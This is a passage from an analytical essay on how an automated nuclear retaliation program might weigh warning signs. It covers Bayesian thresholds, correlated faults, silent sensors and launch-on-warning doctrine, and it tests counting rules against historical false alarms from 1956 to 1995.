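The program should then launch if the expected harm from holding fire is greater than the expected harm from launching. If *C*miss is the cost of a missed attack and *C*false the cost of a false launch, each measured against the right decision in the same situation, this means launching when

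odds of an attack after the signs > *C*false / *C*miss

If a false launch and a missed attack are equally bad, the program should launch when the probability of an attack is above 50%. If a false launch is nine times as bad, it should wait for 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, for 99%. The threshold depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, so nobody has to put an absolute value on a nuclear war, though even the ratio is controversial.

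The next table applies this to the invented example, using a prior of one real attack in a million occasions for calm times and one in a thousand for a crisis.

| Signs present (exactly) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack, calm | Probability of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 5.9 billion | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| Four | 6.6 million | 87% | 99.98% |
| Three | 7,400 | 0.7% | 88% |
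| Two | 8.3 | under 0.001% | 0.8% |

In calm times, even three signs that are thousands of times as likely during an attack as at other times leave the probability of an attack below 1%. If there are 1,000 occasions a year and one in a million is an attack, an attack comes once every thousand years on average. A three-of-five rule would launch by mistake about once a century. That is roughly ten false launches for every real attack, so about nine launches in ten would be mistakes.

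The crisis column is almost the same as the calm column moved down by one row. One more sign multiplies the likelihood ratio by 891, and a crisis multiplies the prior by 1,000, so a crisis counts for slightly more than one extra sign. If the two errors are equally bad, the best rule is to require four of the five signs in calm times and three in a crisis.

Any fixed counting rule therefore assumes a prior and a judgment of how bad each kind of error is, even if its designers never considered them. With the calm prior, launching on four signs makes sense only if a false launch is less than about 6.6 times as bad as a missed attack. Otherwise, the program should require all five. Launching on three in peacetime would make sense only if a missed attack were more than about 130 times as bad as a false launch, or if an attack were much more likely than one in a million.

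American warning practice sets different thresholds depending on the consequences of a mistake. According to Hayes, the Strategic Command instruction accepts more false reports in warning of short-range missiles in a war zone, because troops need to take cover quickly and a false report does them little harm. Warning of an attack on the United States itself has to be unambiguous. Some of the same infrared satellites supply both kinds of warning. The instruction calls the relationship between a system's ability to do its job and its rate of mistaken reports "adjustable", but adds that the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated".

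#### Counting a crisis twice

The prior is hard to separate from the signs because one of the five signs, intelligence that the adversary is preparing for war, could also raise the prior.

NORAD seems to have run into a version of this. Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that it "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Under this two-of-three rule, any two were enough for high confidence, and Blair saw the danger that international tension plus a false alarm from one sensor could convince NORAD of an attack. Barrett and colleagues compare high estimates from strategic intelligence to a prior, and report that in a crisis a positive indication from a single type of sensor would be enough. On that description, the sensors no longer had to confirm each other in a crisis, when a mistake was most dangerous. Borning also expected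 officers to be less ready to dismiss a warning as a computer error during a crisis.

A looser threshold in a crisis can be rational, as the table shows, but the difficulty is deciding how much looser it should be. Suppose the program starts from the crisis prior of one in a thousand and then detects three of the five signs, including the intelligence report. It computes an 88% probability of attack. But if that report was the reason for the crisis prior, the program has counted it twice. It should count only the other four signs, two present and two absent, which gives about 8%. If launching wrongly and holding wrongly are equally bad, the program would launch at 88% and hold at 8%, even though the facts are the same.

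The prior also rests on very little evidence. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study listed by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, defines probability as a degree of belief and warns that the figures "may be fuzzy" when there is little to base them on. In the invented example, four signs give an 87% probability of attack, but dividing the calm prior by ten lowers that to 40%, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 98.5%. Specialists could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten about the chance of nuclear war. Stating the prior at least lets other people challenge a guess that a "four of five" rule would leave hidden.

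### When one fault lights every sign

The calculations so far assume that the signs are independent given whether an attack is under way. When there is no attack, a false satellite report would not make a false radar report any more likely. The very small numbers in the first table come from this assumption. If each of the five sensors gives a false sign on 1% of occasions without an attack, the probability that all five do so together is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

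Now add a common cause to the invented example. Once in a million occasions without an attack, a single fault lights all five signs at once. The chance of five false signs becomes

P(all five, no attack) = *c* + (1 − *c*) · *p*⁵

where *c* is the frequency of the common cause and *p* is each sign's false-alarm probability. With *c* at one in a million, the second term hardly matters. The false-launch rate of five-of-five rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a million, ten thousand times what it was. Four-of-five now errs about 1.05 times in a million occasions, so five-of-five is hardly any safer, and it still misses 41% of attacks. Three-of-five gets only about 10% worse, because it was already making independent mistakes far more often than that.

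All five signs together are now weaker evidence of an attack than exactly four. At the calm prior, the probability of an attack is only 37% with all five signs, but still 87% with exactly four.

This is because the two patterns have different innocent explanations. In a million occasions there is on average one real attack, which has a 59% chance of producing all five signs, and about one common-cause fault, which always produces all five. Five signs are therefore more likely to come from the fault. Exactly four signs can come only from an attack or from four separate errors, and four separate errors at once are very rare.

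The reversal thus depends on the assumption that the fault always sets off all five signs. If half of these faults set off all five and the other half set off only four, the probability of an attack would be about 54% given five signs and about 37% given four. More signs would again be stronger evidence, but neither figure would be very reassuring. Even without this assumption, any fault that sets off several signs together makes their agreement less informative, and one that sets off all of them creates a minimum false-launch rate. Adding more signs would not lower that minimum if the same fault could set them off as well.

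If a program applied the Bayesian rule literally to the original version of the fault, and treated both kinds of error as equally bad, it would launch on four signs and hold on five. No designer would accept that, and no counting rule can express it. A better response would be to look for evidence that distinguishes the fault from an attack, such as timing. In an attack by intercontinental missiles, the satellite report should come several minutes before the radar tracks, and the explosions much later, while many faults would trigger all the signs at once. However, a recording of a simulated attack could also reproduce the right order, and one reached NORAD's live warning system in 1979.

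A common cause can also be a real event rather than a fault. A terrorist nuclear bomb in the capital would set off the explosion sensors and could also cut contact with the leadership. Both readings would be correct, and they are the two signs that Perimeter checks. Barrett and colleagues included nuclear terrorism in their model of accidental war, but had so little information that they let the probability that it would look like an attack by the other country range from 0 to 1.

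The computer that combines the signs can also be a common cause of error. Abdelkader and colleagues note that a system with one central computer has a single point of failure, and an error there can corrupt the final count even if every sensor is working properly. A program might also count one satellite's mistake as two confirmations if the same report arrives twice. The American warning network sends the same sensor data over more than one communication path so that at least one copy gets through, and Hayes describes a function that removes the duplicates.

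#### Can the designers correct for it?

Chair and Varshney's rule can, in principle, be extended to signs that are not independent. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* does this using correlations "of all orders", which measure how pairs, triples and larger groups of signs vary together. If these correlations are all zero, the formula reduces to the original weighted sum. Counting can still work when the dependence is simpler. *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009) uses a counting rule for equally good sensors with a known degree of correlation, but the right threshold depends on the correlation as well as on the quality of the sensors.

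The numbers are hard to get. Five signs have 26 such correlations, from the ten pairs up to the full set of five, and the designers need one set of values for attacks and another for occasions without an attack. Engineers who build networks to detect radio signals can test them on as many signals as they like, but nobody has a record of nuclear missile attacks to measure, so the values for attacks have to come from models and judgement.

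The second set is easier, because occasions without an attack happen all the time, but ordinary operation will not reveal the rare faults that matter most. At 1,000 occasions a year, a fault that occurs on one occasion in a million would appear about once in a thousand years. A system with this fault would have a 96% chance of running for forty years without showing it. The designers would therefore learn almost nothing from forty quiet years about whether their five-of-five rule errs once in ten billion occasions or once in a million. To find out, they would have to look for shared components, software and physical causes, and they could never be sure they had found them all.

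## What should the program make of a missing sign?

A program that finds three of the five signs also has to interpret the two that are missing. There are four main reasons why a sign might not appear:

- There is no attack, and a working sensor has correctly found nothing.
- The attack is real, but it is too early for this sign.
- The sensor or its link has failed, or the enemy has destroyed it.
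- The attack is real but of a kind the designers did not foresee, and it does not produce the sign.

A counting rule treats all four alike, adding one for a sign that is present and nothing for one that is missing. A radar that has searched the sky and found nothing therefore counts the same as a radar that has burned down. The weighted score has a related fault, because it subtracts something for every missing sign as if each sensor were working and had already had time to detect an attack.

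Whether a missing sign has had time to appear can change the probability of attack a great deal. In the invented example, three signs present and two absent gave a 0.7% probability of attack in calm times. Suppose the three are intelligence, satellite reports and radar tracks, and no warhead could have landed yet. The lack of explosions and a working line to the leadership are then hardly any evidence against an attack. Leaving both out gives a likelihood ratio of 90 × 90 × 90, or 729,000, and the probability of attack rises to 42%. The 0.7% figure would be right half an hour later if the sensors were still working and nothing had exploded.

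A program could avoid the confusion by recording four states for each sign instead of two.

| State | When it applies | Effect on the odds of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The sensor registers the sign | Raises them |
| Absent | The sensor works, and an attack should have produced the sign by now | Lowers them |
| Not yet due | An attack would not have produced the sign yet | Hardly changes them |
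| Sensor silent | The sensor or its link has stopped reporting | Depends on what else could explain the silence |

The program has no state for an attack that its designers did not foresee, so it would record the missing signs of such an attack as "absent" and count them as evidence of peace.

### Telling silence from absence

A program can recognise that a sensor has gone silent only if working sensors signal continuously, even when they detect nothing. The American Bomb Alarm System worked this way in the 1960s. According to Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms*, each alarm sent a continuous tone unless it detected an explosion, when it switched to two different tones. If the signal stopped altogether, the sensor or the line had failed. The alarms stood in triangles, far enough apart that two should still report a bomb that destroyed the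 third.

The BMEWS early-warning radars had a similar arrangement. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, the displays at NORAD showed whether each radar site was working and whether there were signs of jamming, as well as predicted launch and impact areas.

Status messages can also cause errors. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to test the lines. Hart and Goldwater, two US senators, found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In June 1980 a faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD then changed the format so that the filler described only the state of the link. A retaliation program would also need different formats for status messages and attack warnings,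 because otherwise a single wrong digit could make a line test look like an attack warning.

The designers also have to decide how the program should treat a sensor that stops reporting. Suppose a three-of-five program loses its radars. If it still requires three signs, now out of four, it catches 95% of attacks in the invented example instead of 99%, and it makes fewer false launches. If it lowers the requirement to two, it catches more than 99%, but false launches become about 60 times as frequent. Keeping the requirement at three seems safer, but only up to a point, because the program would catch 73% of attacks with three sensors left and could never launch with two.

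### The five signs on a clock

The program needs a timetable before it can record a sign as "not yet due". The one below counts from launch and combines the figures of Borning and Marsh with the sequence that Hart and Goldwater describe.

| Sign | Intercontinental missiles | Missiles from submarines near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence of preparations | Before launch, if at all | Before launch, if at all |
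| Launches seen by satellite | Within minutes | Within minutes |
| Objects tracked by radar | By about 15 minutes | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Explosions at home | About 30 minutes | 9 to 12 minutes |
| Contact with the leadership lost | Normally after the first explosions | Normally after the first explosions |

The program needs more than one timetable because an enemy could use both kinds of missile. If the enemy launched both at once, submarine warheads could explode before the northern radars detected the intercontinental missiles. Hart and Goldwater also warn that the submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts. A radar might track the incoming objects and then stop reporting because one of them had hit it.

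The program has to keep counting a sign for some time after it disappears, because a real attack could destroy the sensors that reported it. But if the program keeps each sign on record for an hour, it could add an old false report to a new one. The designers have to choose how long a sign remains valid, and a suitable period for a satellite report would be much too short for intelligence about war preparations.

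#### Three or four is a choice of doctrine

Only three signs normally come before the first explosion, so a three-of-five rule permits launch on warning and a four-of-five rule normally does not. Changing the threshold from three to four, a single digit in the program, would therefore change national policy on when to retaliate.

The argument for acting on three signs is old. The National Security Archive quotes Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, as noting in 1959 that early detection would allow the United States to fire its missiles "before they are destroyed". But according to the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), American officials have usually played down launch on warning and stressed that waiting until after an attack to retaliate would allow more time to analyse the situation.

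Waiting for the explosion requires weapons that can survive it. The Soviet Union spent heavily on missiles that could launch even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government commission in the late 1960s recommended riding out an attack and retaliating afterwards. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but it would still normally wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before giving the order.

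Geography was another reason to wait. The United States had radars in Greenland, but the Soviet Union had none so far forward of its territory, so radar confirmation came late. Satellites could provide a second source of evidence but added little time for a decision.

Podvig's account is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's, in which the Soviets relied on a rapid response once radars had confirmed an attack. Podvig accepts that launch on warning was technically possible, so Korobushin may have been describing what the system could do and Podvig what its designers planned. Russia's present policy is less clear. Its 2020 doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" of a ballistic missile attack, which would allow a launch before any explosion, but Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. A program that applied this doctrine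 would need a definition of "reliable".

Requiring any four signs is also a poor way to make the program wait for an explosion. If a false alarm had already produced three signs and the line to the leadership then failed, the count would reach four without any explosion. Designers who want the program to wait should require that sign specifically, as Perimeter's designers reportedly did.

### Waiting as a third option

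At any moment the program can launch, stand down, or wait for more evidence. Statisticians call this kind of procedure a sequential test. The program launches if the probability of attack rises above an upper threshold, stands down if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise waits.

In the example with a 42% probability of attack, waiting can make a wrong decision much less likely. If the two errors are equally bad and the program has to make a final decision at once, it should not launch, which leaves a 42% chance that a real attack goes unanswered. If it can wait until explosions are due, the explosion sensors will either raise the probability to 98.5% or lower it to about 7%, and the chance of a wrong decision falls to about 5%.

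A real attack might destroy missiles during the wait. On these figures, waiting is still better unless the delay would destroy about 98% of the value of retaliating. A country with missile submarines at sea would lose far less than that, but one that kept all its missiles in a few known silos might lose close to that much.

More evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose the program had already calculated a 99.9% probability of an attack, and the explosion sensors then registered nothing. The probability would fall only to 99%, and the program would launch anyway, so waiting would have made no difference. This result depends on the invented one-in-ten chance that the sensors miss an attack. Real sensors would be much less likely to miss hundreds of explosions, so detecting none would be stronger evidence against an attack, and waiting would be more useful.

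#### What one more minute costs

Waiting another minute is riskier late in an attack than early on. If a Minuteman needs seven minutes from the decision to reach a safe altitude, and the warheads arrive 30 minutes after the enemy's launch, the decision must come by about minute 23. Until then, waiting loses no missiles, provided that somebody can still give the order. At minute ten, a few more minutes could bring radar confirmation, but at minute 22, another minute would probably bring only a longer radar track. The explosions that would confirm the attack would come too late to launch the missiles in the silos.

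Submarine missiles leave almost no time to wait. If they are aimed at the silos, the last safe moment to decide comes 2 to 5 minutes after launch, which is also when the radars first detect them.

A state can make waiting less risky by taking steps it can reverse. Podvig describes a Soviet "preliminary command" that leaders could give after a warning. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command made it possible to transmit one but did not itself order a launch, so leaders could give it on weaker evidence. They would wait for confirmation and could still decide not to respond. Podvig suggests that they might have let a single explosion pass as an accident.

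Even this step was risky, because the command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch, under conditions much like Perimeter's. The command gave the leaders more time, but it also removed a barrier to launching without them.

### When a line goes dead

In late 1961 the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, had to interpret a silence of this kind. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) described the incident in the *Washington Star*. At five in the morning, a signal board at the command's headquarters in Omaha indicated trouble at the two BMEWS radar stations. The officers knew an enemy might destroy those stations first. They tried to check with the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

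A Soviet attack and a communications failure both seemed unlikely. Although the crisis over Berlin was at its height, there were no intelligence reports of Soviet preparations, and the multiple circuits were supposed to make a simultaneous failure impossible. General Thomas Power, the commander, ordered the alert bombers to their runways. Communications came back after just over four minutes. The backup lines all ran together at one point, where the fault had occurred.

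Ray's history shows how easily planners could have overlooked this. Thule, in Greenland, had two routes to Colorado Springs. One used an undersea cable to Newfoundland and then crossed the eastern and southern United States, while the other went by radio through Baffin Island and Labrador. The routes were far apart for most of the way, but both ended at Colorado Springs.

The shared point was a common cause of failure, and the belief that the lines were independent made the silence more alarming than it should have been. Suppose each of two lines is dead one time in a thousand without an attack. If the lines fail independently, both will be dead one time in a million. If every failure comes from a shared point, both will be dead one time in a thousand, so a double silence is a thousand times weaker as evidence of attack.

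Later accounts differ on the details. Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog, dates the failure to 24 November and blames a technician's error at a microwave link near Colorado Springs. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, blames a telephone switch in Colorado and says a bomber's direct contact with a radar station prevented a response. It also mentions three radar stations, but the third, in England, did not open until 1963. Fryklund, who wrote closer to the event, does not mention the bomber, though his article reflects the view of officials who wanted to show that the safeguards had worked.

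The Bomb Alarm System later offered a way to check whether a nuclear explosion had silenced a radar. NORAD's *NUDET, Bomb Alarm and B/C Reporting Systems* records that it became operational in September 1962, with sensors at both radar stations and at 98 places in the United States. If a radar went silent while the bomb alarm beside it still sent its normal tone, a nuclear explosion was an unlikely cause. But the alarms used commercial telephone and telegraph lines, which the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* lists as a weakness. One fault might therefore have silenced both a radar and its alarm.

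#### Fifty missiles out of contact

Almost half a century later, on 23 October 2010, launch control centres in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the American force. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, reported that the break lasted nearly 45 minutes. Investigators traced it to a circuit card an eighth of an inch out of place, according to Burns (2013), in *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*.

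The centres regularly query each missile about its condition, which is meant to reveal any loss of contact. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that these queries had fallen out of sync and jammed one another, helping to cause a loss of contact. The same fault had occurred in 1998, and Burns reports that the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations made then.

The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, and an airborne control centre could have taken over, so the failure probably did not weaken deterrence much. The main difficulty for a program that has to interpret silence is timing. Troops inspected all 50 sites and found no damage or sabotage, but according to Cronk this took several hours, far longer than a missile's flight.

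A delay would have helped in only one of these cases. Ignoring silences shorter than five minutes would have filtered out the 1961 failure. The 2010 failure lasted longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, so a delay long enough to filter it out would have been too long for launch on warning. The program would have needed other evidence, such as data from working sensors showing that they had detected no launches or explosions.

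#### Deliberate interference

An adversary might also silence a sensor or link on purpose. If the program treats silence as no sign of attack, an attacker benefits from disabling sensors. If it treats silence as a sign of attack, anyone able to break a link, including a third country, could bring it closer to a launch. Treating silence as neutral reduces both dangers, but enough silent sensors would still prevent a response to a real attack.

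A sensor can also keep reporting after someone has interfered with it. Lindsay (2019) points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that intruders must keep their access secret to go on using it. A compromised sensor might therefore appear healthy and report that nothing was happening, and the program would record the sign as "absent". Lindsay recommends backup sensors and links, with varied designs so that they don't all share one weakness. Both measures make the system more expensive and harder to run, and the shared point in 1961 shows that backups can be less separate than they look.

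### Attacks outside the list

The early-warning radars also show how hard it is to foresee every form of attack. The planners of BMEWS expected missiles to take the shortest route, over the North Pole. According to Ray, the stations in Alaska and Greenland would have missed low-flying missiles from a certain area, so the planners had to modify one of the Alaskan radars to detect them. They later planned changes to detect missiles launched from submarines. The Defense Department refused a request for another radar to cover a low-altitude gap between Greenland and England.

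If missiles came through such a gap, every radar could be working perfectly and still detect nothing. The program would record "absent", the only one of the four states that counts against an attack. It would be following its specification correctly, as the Mars Polar Lander's software did in 1999. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) reports that the lander's software misidentified turbulence as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still descending. Its designers had not properly communicated the conditions it would meet.

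As a safeguard, the program could refuse to launch when the signs do not fit any expected sequence. Officers used much the same test in June 1980. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers dismissed the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the command posts were receiving different data, and the supposed launches followed no logical pattern. But the senators asked whether those officers could have dealt with a real attack that began amid stray data. A program with this safeguard might dismiss such an attack as a malfunction.

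## What would these rules have done in past false alarms?

If the program had counted only what its sensors detected, none of the six best-known false alarms would have produced more than two of the five signs, so neither a three-of-five nor a four-of-five rule would have triggered a launch. A program that accepted every report and display as true could have found three or four signs in half of them.

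These counts are reconstructions. Nobody was running such a program, some of the sensors did not exist yet, and the accounts often disagree about times and numbers.

### Four reports in one night

On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, four alarming reports came in, the first of them to the American military headquarters in Europe. Borning retells the episode from a book by Paul Bracken on nuclear command, and gives the innocent explanation for each report:

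- Unidentified jets were flying over Turkey. They turned out to be a flock of swans.
- A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters were over Syria. They were part of an official escort for the Syrian president.
- A British bomber had gone down over Syria, presumably because the MiGs had shot at it. The real cause was a mechanical fault.
- A Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles, perhaps to prepare for war. It was on a scheduled exercise.

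General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then consisted of a single massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. It is unclear how long it took to explain all four reports.

None of these reports came from a sensor that could detect missiles. In the five-sign illustration, they all count as one sign, intelligence that the adversary is preparing for war. But a program that treated each report as a separate sign would have counted four, enough to satisfy either rule.

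No single fault linked the four reports. Headquarters receive many reports, and in a crisis people look for the ones that seem hostile. If 200 reports arrive each night and each has a 2% chance of looking like part of an attack, an average night would produce four alarming reports. The count is meaningful only if the designers decide in advance which reports belong to which sign and estimate how many would arrive in peacetime.

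### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and NORAD's warning system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the system reported dozens of missiles and NORAD went to its highest level of alert. It is unclear how long the alert lasted or what first made officers doubt the warning.

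The radar supplied one sign, so neither rule would have triggered a launch. Only three kinds of sign were available at the time, because the first satellites of the American infrared warning system did not reach orbit until 1970 and the Bomb Alarm System was not yet in full operation. A four-of-five rule therefore could not have triggered a launch even in a real attack.

According to Borning, the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. That figure could only reflect the explanations the system's designers had considered, and nobody had thought of the moon. A program that accepted 99.9% as the probability of an attack would have launched unless its designers considered a false launch at least 999 times as bad as a missed attack. A counting rule would have recorded one sign, regardless of the figure. Letting each sensor report its confidence, as Thomopoulos and colleagues suggested,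 is therefore an improvement only if that confidence is justified.

### A training tape

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and the alternate command post at Fort Ritchie, Maryland, showed a massive Soviet attack. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Minuteman launch control centres then received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

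The apparent attack came from a training tape. According to Borning, somebody had mistakenly fed it into a NORAD computer that was also connected by mistake to the live warning system. Officers ended the alert after six minutes, once they had checked the raw satellite data and called the radar stations, none of which had detected anything.

UPI (2019) says the analysts saw the apparent attack at 3 a.m., but Forden says it was shortly before 9 a.m. UPI may have confused this alarm with the one that led to a 3 a.m. telephone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates that call to June 1980.

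The tape is the clearest real example of a common cause. It showed a realistic attack, so a program that checked whether the signs arrived in the right order might well have accepted it. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning appeared in more than one place, so it did not look like a local fault. But the agreement between command posts provided almost no confirmation, because the same false data fed all of their displays.

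A program connected directly to the satellites and radars would have counted no signs of attack. One that read NORAD's output would have counted at least two, launches and incoming objects, and perhaps a third if the tape had gone on to simulate explosions. It would have reached three immediately if its designers had carelessly counted each command post as a separate confirmation.

### The failed chip, minute by minute

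Seven months later, a faulty chip at NORAD began putting false numbers into the messages that tested the lines to other command posts. Podvig's reconstruction, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), dates the start of the problem to 28 May. For about six seconds, displays at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles, and displays at the alternate command post showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD started a technical investigation.

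The main alarm came on 3 June. The times below are Podvig's, in Eastern Daylight Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display clears, and the crews shut down their engines |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
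| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference; soon afterwards a display shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer brings in more senior officers |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
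| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

The alarm lasted 33 minutes, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Borning writes that it was cancelled after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. That is close to the time of NORAD's first all-clear, so he may be describing only the opening phase.

The sensors again detected no signs of attack, but the displays showed submarine launches, intercontinental missiles supposedly tracked by the northern radars, and 220 missiles that had landed. A program that read the displays and treated a reported landing as an explosion could have counted three signs from one broken chip. It would then have launched under a three-of-five rule, but not under a four-of-five rule.

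#### Did the people help?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people correctly judged the false data and prevented any irreversible step. Podvig thinks having a person in the loop guarantees very little. Officers could see from the satellites and radars that nothing was coming, but still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers.

Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for calling in senior officers at 02:49, nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false. The senators explained it as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, which Podvig calls "way too generous". He thinks the officers were following a checklist. It had no entry for a display they neither trusted nor understood, and they apparently did not feel free to add one.

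The events of 6 June support him. NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to find the fault, and the error recurred. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the alternate command post's showed 2,020. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although it knew the system had been producing false messages. It continued the alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

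Podvig traces this behaviour to the assumption, built into the procedures, that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute. He also asks what would have happened if the display had shown an AI program's assessment instead of plain numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the program had reached its conclusion.

His evidence of the confusion is strong, but his evidence of how close it came to causing a launch is weaker. SAC sent crews to their aircraft but could reverse that step, as he accepts. The incident also doesn't clearly favour people over software, because the result would have depended on what the software read. The displays wouldn't have affected a program that read only the sensors, but a program that read only the displays would have had no way to check them.

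SAC changed its own rule afterwards. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The new instruction, under most conditions, was to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. In effect, SAC had required only one sign, and now asked for a second source even for a step it could reverse.

### Sunlight and a research rocket

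On 26 September 1983, shortly after midnight in Moscow, the Soviet satellite system reported the launch of several American missiles. Forden explains that the satellites watched the edge of the Earth at a shallow angle so that rising missiles would stand out against the black of space. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite's sensor.

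Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker that monitored the satellites. He later said he judged the alarm false because "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". The system was also new.

Sources disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the Russian research institute PIR Center, quotes an interview in which Petrov said he called the command after two minutes and reported a false alarm. The article argues that the decision was never his, because a higher centre had to check the satellite report against other sensors before it went to the leadership, and the satellite system was still on trial. The article is openly hostile to Petrov and relies heavily on one retired general, but its account of the procedure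 fits Podvig's description of Soviet practice. He writes that radars normally had to confirm a satellite warning and that the leaders would normally wait for nuclear explosions.

The satellites supplied one sign. Intelligence might have supplied another, since Kataev's department in the Central Committee considered these years a "pre-wartime period". With at most two signs, a two-of-five rule might have triggered a launch, but a three-of-five rule would not have. A third false sign, such as a failed communication line to the leadership, would have satisfied the three-of-five rule.

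Petrov doubted the alarm because the satellites reported only five missiles. A rule that counts signs of attack would have recorded a launch as present whether they reported five or five hundred. The designers could add a minimum number of missiles, but a small strike aimed at the leadership might then fall below it.

The Norwegian alarm of 25 January 1995 involved a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles. According to Forden, Russian radar operators thought it flew like an American Trident missile, which might explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase that connects the president with his military advisers. The alarm occurred even though notice of the launch had gone out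 beforehand.

The rules would have counted one sign of attack, the radar warning. Forden is fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no massive attack, because Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields around the clock. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch everything. But the satellites could reveal little about the rocket itself, because a real Trident fired from the Norwegian Sea would have been launched outside the fields they were watching. A program should therefore have treated the lack of a satellite warning as evidence against a mass attack from America, but not against a single missile launched nearby.

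### What the rules would have done

The table gives two counts of signs for each alarm. The lower count includes only signs that came from sensors or intelligence, with each kind counted once. The higher count is what a carelessly written program might have reached by accepting every report or display as true.

| Alarm | Duration | Lower count | Higher count | Rule met by the higher count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
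| November 1956 | Unclear | 1 (intelligence) | 4 | Three-of-five and four-of-five |
| October 1960 | Unclear | 1 (radar) | 1 | Neither |
| November 1979 | 6 minutes | 0 | 3 | Three-of-five |
| June 1980 | 33 minutes | 0 | 3 | Three-of-five |
| September 1983 | A few minutes | 1 (satellite) | 2 | Neither |
| January 1995 | Probably under 10 minutes | 1 (radar) | 1 | Neither |

The definition of a sign would have mattered more than the threshold. Requiring four signs instead of three would have prevented two of the three careless launches. Counting each kind of sign only once, and only from its own source, would have prevented all three.

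The moon, the sunlight and the rocket each caused a false alarm through one kind of sensor. The tape and the chip put false data into equipment that served several command posts, without affecting any sensor. Requiring two physically different sensors is a good defence against a rising moon, but it helps against a training tape only if somebody, or the program, checks the sensors separately from the computer that combines their data.

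None of the six alarms involved a real explosion or a lost connection to the leadership, so they hardly test the signs on which Perimeter depended. The communications failure of 1961 comes closest to doing so.

#### Alarms outside the famous six

Hart and Goldwater list two less well-known alarms serious enough to bring senior officers into the discussion. In one, on 3 October 1979, a single radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a launch and an impact, so there was again only one sign of attack. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that Colonel William Odom, who took the call as Brzezinski's military assistant, told Brzezinski it was "chilling". The call left Odom wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

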